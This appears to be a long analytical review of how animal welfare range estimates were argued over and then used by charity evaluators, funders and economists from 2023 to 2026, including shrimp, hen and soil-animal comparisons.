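- If feelings are a common currency for choosing, an animal needs to rank only the options it has in mind. Human working memory may hold as few as four items, which leaves little room for a gap between humans and chickens.
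- If pain teaches animals to avoid danger, chickens might need stronger pain than humans, who can work out for themselves why an injury is worth avoiding.

The working-memory argument is weak, because the number of options an animal can rank doesn't determine how strongly it feels about them. Fischer's evolutionary argument is better. If new mental abilities had made stronger feelings useful, the strongest feelings should concern the things those abilities deal with. Yet the worst human pains, like those of other animals, come from injury, hunger and thirst rather than from long-term concerns such as saving for retirement.

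*The acuity problem* (2026) imagines an animal with only two levels of pain, one for mild hunger and fear of drowning, the other for starvation. Because mild hunger and fear of drowning feel equally bad, the animal may risk its life for a leaf floating on a puddle. Evolution could correct this by adding a level between the two, without changing how starvation feels. The number of levels therefore can't show how bad the worst one is, which undermines any inference from a simple mind to strong pain as much as the inference to weak pain. The animal's choices show which pain it finds worse but don't show how much either hurts.

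With so little evidence about absolute intensity, the estimates depend heavily on the starting assumption. Assuming no difference until someone proves one is itself a strong prior, though Fischer presents this default as a way of not giving prior beliefs much weight. His post argues only that equality wouldn't be surprising, and he says outright that he isn't claiming it is correct. Putting the burden of proof on anyone who claims a difference goes further than that argument. The team also applied the rule inconsistently, since scoring unstudied traits as absent assumes differences without evidence.

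Laing's commenters argued about what a neutral starting point would be. One proposed equal weight for every individual. Another thought it at least as natural to start from equal weight for every cell, atom or neuron. The first commenter answered that individuals have experiences and neurons don't, but the second wasn't sure. Equal weight per neuron would give a chicken a starting weight of 0.0026 relative to a human, instead of 1.

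A more agnostic person might spread their probability for a chicken's welfare range evenly on a logarithmic scale from a millionth to one, so that each of the six tenfold bands is equally likely. The median would then be 0.001, far below anything the team published for chickens, but the mean would be about 0.07. Extending the scale down to a trillionth only halves the mean. Fischer's default changes the chicken figure by a factor of roughly five to ten for someone who maximises expected value, and by far more for someone who uses medians.

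### Giving neurons a larger role

Grilo prefers a formula in which neurons moderate the effect of behaviour. It multiplies an animal's neuron count, as a fraction of the human count, by its 2023 median welfare range, then takes the square root to get the geometric mean. For chickens this gives √(0.00256 × 0.332) = 0.029, less than a tenth of the published figure. An ordinary average of the same two numbers would be 0.167.

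The choice between the two kinds of average depends on what the numbers represent. If neuron counts and trait counts are rival theories, someone who maximises expected welfare should take the ordinary average, weighted by how likely each theory is. The geometric mean makes sense if neurons and traits jointly determine the range, which is closer to what Grilo has in mind. One objection to that view, which Brobin takes from Shriver, is that many neurons may have nothing to do with feeling. Brobin adds that neurons differ in size, firing rate and number of connections.

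Grilo also found a simple rule that explains 78.6% of the variance in the book's welfare ranges. The rule divides an animal's neuron count by the human count and raises the result to the power 0.188. The next table applies it to the neuron counts that Grilo lists.

| Species | Neurons | 2024 mean | Neuron share to the power 0.188 | Grilo's geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 430 million | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.051 |
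| Chickens | 220 million | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.029 |
| Octopuses | 500 million | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.035 |
| Carp | 13 million | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.0037 |
| Shrimp | 80,000 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.00017 |
| Black soldier flies | 350,000 | 0.073 | 0.10 | 0.00023 |

The rule fits the book's figures for pigs, chickens and carp well, but the book's figure for shrimp is almost four times what the rule predicts. The exponent of 0.188 also means that the number of neurons matters very little, since an animal with a tenth as many has a welfare range only about a third smaller. Part of the fit is built in, because the neurophysiological model uses neuron counts and has 30% of the weight. Brobin suggests that the rest may arise because animals need more neurons to have more of the traits on the list. If so, the fit is not evidence that having more neurons makes feelings stronger.

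Grilo considers any exponent from 0 to 2 reasonable. For chickens, these exponents give welfare ranges from equal to the human range to less than a hundred-thousandth of it. The right exponent depends partly on what the intensity of a pain is. If intensity is how much the pain takes over an animal's attention and choices, pain can take over a small brain as completely as a large one. If it is a physical quantity, like electric charge, more brain tissue could produce more of it.

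## How charities, funders and economists have used the figures, 2023 to 2026

The organisations that rank animal charities use the estimates most. They seldom use the published table unchanged. They multiply the welfare ranges by estimates of how much pain a programme prevents, and those estimates can change the result more than the ranges do.

### Suffering-adjusted days

Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), which recommends charities to donors, first used Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges in its 2023 reviews, where they partly determined the score from 1 to 7 that it gave each group of animals. ACE's *How We Evaluate Charities* describes a similar model for choosing which applicants to examine, with the welfare range as one of five factors.

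Since 2024, Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) has also used the ranges to estimate what a charity achieves per dollar. As its *Evaluation Criteria* explains, ACE measures this in suffering-adjusted days (SADs), a unit it adapted from Ambitious Impact (AIM), an organisation that helps people start charities. One SAD is a day of "disabling" pain for one human. Disabling is the third of four levels on the Welfare Footprint Institute's pain scale: annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating.

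AIM's *SADs (Suffering-Adjusted Days)* (2024) gives the main formula, which in words is

SADs = probability of sentience × welfare range × days in pain, weighted by intensity.

AIM averages this with a second estimate, which gets less weight and assumes that suffering rises in proportion to the death rate. AIM multiplies both estimates by the animal's welfare range, so doubling the range doubles the animal's SADs.

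AIM weights the simulation's mixture results with and without neuron counts by its own confidence in each, rather than using the published medians. It also combines Rethink Priorities' probabilities of sentience with Open Philanthropy's and its own older ones. In the discussion under *Announcing ACE's 2025 Charity Recommendations*, Grilo reports a resulting estimate of 0.199 for shrimp, the product of a 0.433 probability of sentience and a welfare range of 0.460 conditional on sentience. The estimate is close to the 2023 mean of 0.19 and more than six times the 2023 median, which Fischer recommended at the time.

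Animal Charity Evaluators' *Shrimp Welfare Project*, a 2025 review of a charity that works on farmed shrimp, estimates the effects of two programmes in suffering-adjusted days (SADs). In the first, the charity gives producers electrical stunners so that shrimp don't suffocate or die in ice slurry. ACE estimates that each dollar helps about 10,000 shrimp and averts 48 SADs, or about seven minutes of disabling pain per shrimp in human terms. The second, smaller programme removes sludge from Indian shrimp ponds and gets farmers to stock them less densely. Each dollar helps only about 1,000 shrimp but averts 729 SADs, because the animals benefit for most of their lives.

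### Why ACE hedges

ACE gave these estimates only moderate weight in its verdict on the charity, and elsewhere it has overridden such numbers. In 2025 it recommended Sociedade Vegetariana Brasileira, estimated at 10 SADs per dollar, but not Legal Impact for Chickens, estimated at 343. ACE explained that the higher figure depended on hypothetical court victories.

It also reports the number of animals helped per dollar, as a safeguard against errors in the SADs. Grilo objects that this favours programmes for small animals. The objection is sound, since a plain head count amounts to giving every species the same welfare range. That is the most extreme assumption about welfare ranges, which makes it an odd safeguard against uncertainty about them.

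ACE's published uncertainty intervals are much too narrow to be useful. For shrimp stunning, the interval runs from 43 to 53 SADs per dollar. When a reader asked how anyone could be so sure, ACE answered that it can count the shrimp on partner farms fairly well and that it uses a single value for the SADs themselves. The interval therefore leaves out uncertainty about sentience, welfare range and pain intensity, the most doubtful parts of the calculation.

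Pain intensity may be the worst of these. Academic studies implied that excruciating pain is about 7 times as bad as hurtful pain, while surveys of animal advocates and effective altruists implied about 63,000 times. For 2025, AIM gave the studies 45% of the weight and the surveys 55%, and used an overall ratio of roughly 1,000, which is about their weighted geometric mean. After further research, AIM cut the ratio to about 50, a twentyfold change in one year. The median welfare range for shrimp changed by a smaller factor between 2023 and the book.

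Grilo thinks even 1,000 is too low, and offered a $10,000 bet that most people would prefer ten hours of hurtful pain to twelve minutes of the pain of severe burns or dismemberment. A researcher who had worked on the new ratio disagreed, citing a study of 37 women who had just given birth. About a third preferred two hours of pain at 9 out of 10 to eighteen hours at 1 out of 10. Grilo replied that labour pain rated 9 may not be excruciating, the top level of the Welfare Footprint scale, which people can't bear for more than moments. That seems right, and if so, the study can't show whether the ratio is too high or too low.

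Since April 2026, AIM has put separate results for each level of pain first and kept the combined SAD for information only. *Growth Research, a Methods Site, and SADs 2.0 (AIM Research Update)* (Fairless, Murar and Cox, 2026) announced the change. Grilo asked why AIM doesn't also stop adding up pain across species, since he thinks comparing an hour of disabling pain in a shrimp with an hour in a human is harder than comparing two pains in one human. He puts the shrimp's hour anywhere from a trillionth as bad as the human's to equally bad, but his stated exponents of 0 to 1 on neuron counts only go down to a millionth, and a trillionth needs an exponent of 2. He proposed listing the pain-days, the combined total and the total adjusted for welfare range side by side, so that readers can substitute their own values at each step. Fairless said AIM would consider it.

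### Shrimp or hens

Animal Charity Evaluators' (ACE) *Animal Welfare Observatory*, a review of a Spanish charity, estimates that the charity's cage-free campaign helps about eight hens per dollar, which ACE equates to 26 suffering-adjusted days (SADs). Dividing each programme's SADs by the welfare range used to calculate them gives the days of pain averted before any adjustment for species. Multiplying those days by a different welfare range then shows how much the choice of range matters to a donor.

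For shrimp, the divisor is 0.199, which gives 241 suffering-adjusted days (SADs) per dollar for stunning and about 3,660 for the ponds. For hens, the table's assumed value is 0.33, close to the 2023 mean, which gives 79 SADs per dollar.

| Welfare ranges | Shrimp stunning | Indian shrimp ponds | Cage-free hens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE's 2025 results | 48 | 729 | 26 |
| 2023 medians | 7 | 114 | 26 |
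| 2024 means | 65 | 989 | 32 |
| Grilo's geometric means | 0.04 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

A dollar spent on hens does more than three times as much good as a dollar spent on stunning shrimp under the 2023 median estimates, but half as much under the book's mean estimates. The pond programme does more good per dollar than spending on hens under either set of estimates, but less once neuron counts are weighted heavily.

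Using a different pain scale can keep the ranking unchanged despite all this. Grilo's own estimate, in *Cost-effectiveness of Shrimp Welfare Project's Humane Slaughter Initiative* (2024), is 639 DALYs per dollar. It assumes that each dollar helps 15,000 shrimp and that the benefit to each equals 1.37 extra years of nearly perfect shrimp life, or 0.0426 DALYs at the 2023 median welfare range. This requires the worst pain to be enormously intense, since a few minutes of dying must outweigh more than a year of happiness. If a year of disabling pain is worth about one DALY, Grilo's result is nearly 5,000 times ACE's, although ACE gives shrimp a welfare range six times as large.

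Grilo's matching estimate for cage-free campaigns is 4.59 DALYs per dollar, about 140 times lower than for stunning. With his geometric means, stunning is still better, at 3.5 DALYs per dollar to 0.4. Cage-free campaigns come out ahead only with a plain neuron count, at about 0.035 DALYs per dollar to 0.02. The choice of welfare range therefore matters fairly little to a donor who thinks suffocation is thousands of times worse than ordinary pain, but it matters more to one who accepts ACE's scale.

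### Rethink Priorities' own tools

In 2023, Rethink Priorities built the ranges into a public calculator, the Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model. With its default settings, $1,000 averts 709 DALYs if spent on a cage-free campaign, 360 if spent on reducing ammonia in shrimp ponds, and zero, after rounding, if spent on improving shrimp slaughter. Grilo's figure for the same kind of slaughter work would be 639,000 DALYs.

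The gap comes mostly from how each method treats short, intense pain, so the same welfare ranges can make a slaughter reform look like a very good or a very poor use of money. Sagar Shah's 2024 study for Rethink Priorities has a similar result for fish. Shah used the project's placeholder ranges and gave most weight to how long pain lasts. He estimated that campaigns to stun farmed fish in Europe cost between $10,400 and $114 million per DALY, compared with around $50 for the best global health programmes.

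Animal Ask, which advises campaigners on what to ask for, also uses the welfare ranges. In *Modelling the outcomes of animal welfare interventions*, it describes combining them with the Welfare Footprint approach to pain, though the result is only a small part of its research.

### Open Philanthropy

*Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare* (2023) used Rethink Priorities' ranges to argue that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, since renamed Coefficient Giving, should raise animal welfare's share of its spending on present-day causes over several years until that share approached a majority. It claimed that this conclusion holds even if a unit of human welfare counts for 100 times as much as a unit of animal welfare. Open Philanthropy's old estimate supports this. It found chicken campaigns 10,000 times as good as global health charities if chickens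 and humans count equally. Multiplying by 0.332, Rethink Priorities' estimate for chickens, and dividing by 100 leaves the campaigns about 33 times as good.

The post also asked Open Philanthropy to state how much weight it gives to goods other than pleasure, and how much extra weight it gives humans for being human. Emily Oehlsen, who led its grantmaking in global health and wellbeing, replied that it had shared little of its thinking and had a lot more work to do. In a further reply, she said Open Philanthropy was unsure whether it should try to equalise the value of the last dollar across the two areas. The alternative was its existing policy of worldview diversification, which divides a budget among several moral outlooks rather than giving it all to the one with the highest estimated return. If Open Philanthropy became confident both that it should equalise and that the gap was large,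 she expected it to change the split, but only after giving staff plenty of notice.

Under worldview diversification, a higher welfare range for chickens means that the animal budget is achieving a great deal, but it doesn't mean that the budget should grow. No documents support the claim that the ranges have set the funder's split between people and animals.

Several critics of the numbers still favoured animal work. *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin*, a follow-up from 2024, quotes Carl Shulman, who was not persuaded by the Moral Weight Project but favoured animal work at the margin because so few people fund it. Another critic preferred neuron counts and still found that animal charities came out about ten times ahead. The dispute over method therefore matters less when choosing between chickens and people than when choosing between chickens and shrimp.

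### Putting a price on welfare

Economists have been more interested in the approach than in the particular figures. In *Monetizing Animal Welfare Impacts for Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2024), Mark Budolfson, Romain Espinosa, Fischer and Nicolas Treich proposed a way to include animals in benefit-cost analysis. Governments already put a money value on a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of healthy human life. Their framework multiplies the number of animals a policy affects by the change in their quality of life and by their species' potential for wellbeing, which gives animal QALYs that a government can price in the same way. The welfare ranges can be used as the measure of a species' potential. They don't apply the framework to any particular programme.

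A finance ministry might hesitate to use these figures because nearly any cage ban would pass a cost-benefit test based on them. Suppose a human QALY is worth $100,000, and moving a hen out of a cage raises her welfare by a quarter of the distance between zero and her minimum. With the book's range of 0.40, the benefit is 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10 QALYs, or $10,000 per hen per year. If she lays 300 eggs a year, that is about $33 an egg. Grilo's geometric mean of 0.029 would give about $2.40 an egg, still several times what most shoppers pay.

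Sophia Dusel and Christine Wieck review the whole field in *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions*. They turn the competing moral assumptions into a checklist and leave policy analysts to choose among them. Fischer explained why donors need a common unit in a 2024 law journal article, and in 2025 he argued for using numerical welfare scales in public policy too. These works defend or examine the practice of putting numbers on animal welfare. Someone could accept that practice and still reject the welfare range estimate of 0.40 for chickens.

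### Wild animals

Rethink Priorities did not assess any species as a wild population. Some of its results apply to wild animals, since a wild carp presumably has the same welfare range as a farmed one. But the range doesn't show whether wild carp mostly suffer, and the project collected no evidence on that.

Evaluators have had to improvise when applying the estimates. In 2023, Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) used one species to represent each group of animals, including wild animals, although Rethink Priorities had recommended population-weighted averages. This choice could matter a great deal for wild animals, a group that includes both elephants and ants.

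Others have tried to estimate total welfare across the world. This requires a head count and an average level of welfare as well as a welfare range, and the project supplies only the range. One early attempt assumed that no animal's range could exceed the human figure of 1, until Duffy pointed out that the estimates have no such cap.

The smallest animals are so numerous that they dominate any such total. Assuming that welfare per animal is proportional to the square root of its neuron count, Grilo estimates that the welfare of springtails, mites and nematodes in the soil, whether good or bad, adds up to over a million times that of all wild mammals. On the same assumption, he calculates that donations to public health in poor countries affect soil animals about 100,000 times as much per dollar as cage-free campaigns affect welfare, because people who survive need food, and growing it changes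 which animals live in the soil. He doesn't know whether the effect is good or bad. The conclusion of a comment under *Shrimp Welfare Project's 100B Ambition* is that no known programme reliably improves animal welfare.

Grilo has made this argument about Wild Animal Initiative, a research funder that ACE recommends. It had granted $4.9 million to projects on vertebrates and $0.46 million to projects on invertebrates, so the invertebrate share was about 9%. Grilo found no projects on springtails, mites or nematodes. The charity replied that many projects develop methods for use across species, and ACE agreed that a young field needs a broad base of scientists before it concentrates on the most numerous animals.

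In 2025 Grilo extended the comparison from nematodes to microorganisms, which far outweigh everything else in it, including nematodes. Fischer replied that his team built its models for certain decisions and that the models don't extend to microorganisms. Grilo then asked at what point the models stop applying.

The question is fair but hard to answer, as nematodes show. Duffy gave the roundworm *C. elegans* a mean probability of sentience of 0.068. The book's equality model, with its 10% weight, would give any such animal at least 0.0068 of the human welfare range. Ecologists estimate that the world's soils hold about 4.4 × 10²⁰ nematodes, so their combined capacity for welfare would be more than 300 million times humanity's. The team did not choose the 10% weight with worms in mind. It does no harm in a comparison of pigs and chickens, but it determines the whole result for nematodes.

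The problem remains without the equality model. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, about 3.5 billionths of the human number. If welfare ranges followed neuron counts, nematodes would still have about 13 times humanity's combined capacity for welfare using the mean probability of sentience, and about three quarters of it using Duffy's median of 0.004. So Fischer can't draw the boundary just by choosing a more conservative formula. He needs a reason to distrust all the formulas below some level of evidence. The best available reason is that the team searched for some ninety traits in each farmed species but never did so for nematodes. Shrimp are inside the boundary by that standard, but only narrowly, because their probability of sentience in 2023 was taken from the estimate for crabs.

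New research could extend the trait searches to wild species or replace the borrowed priors. In January 2026, Rethink Priorities said it had no update scheduled.
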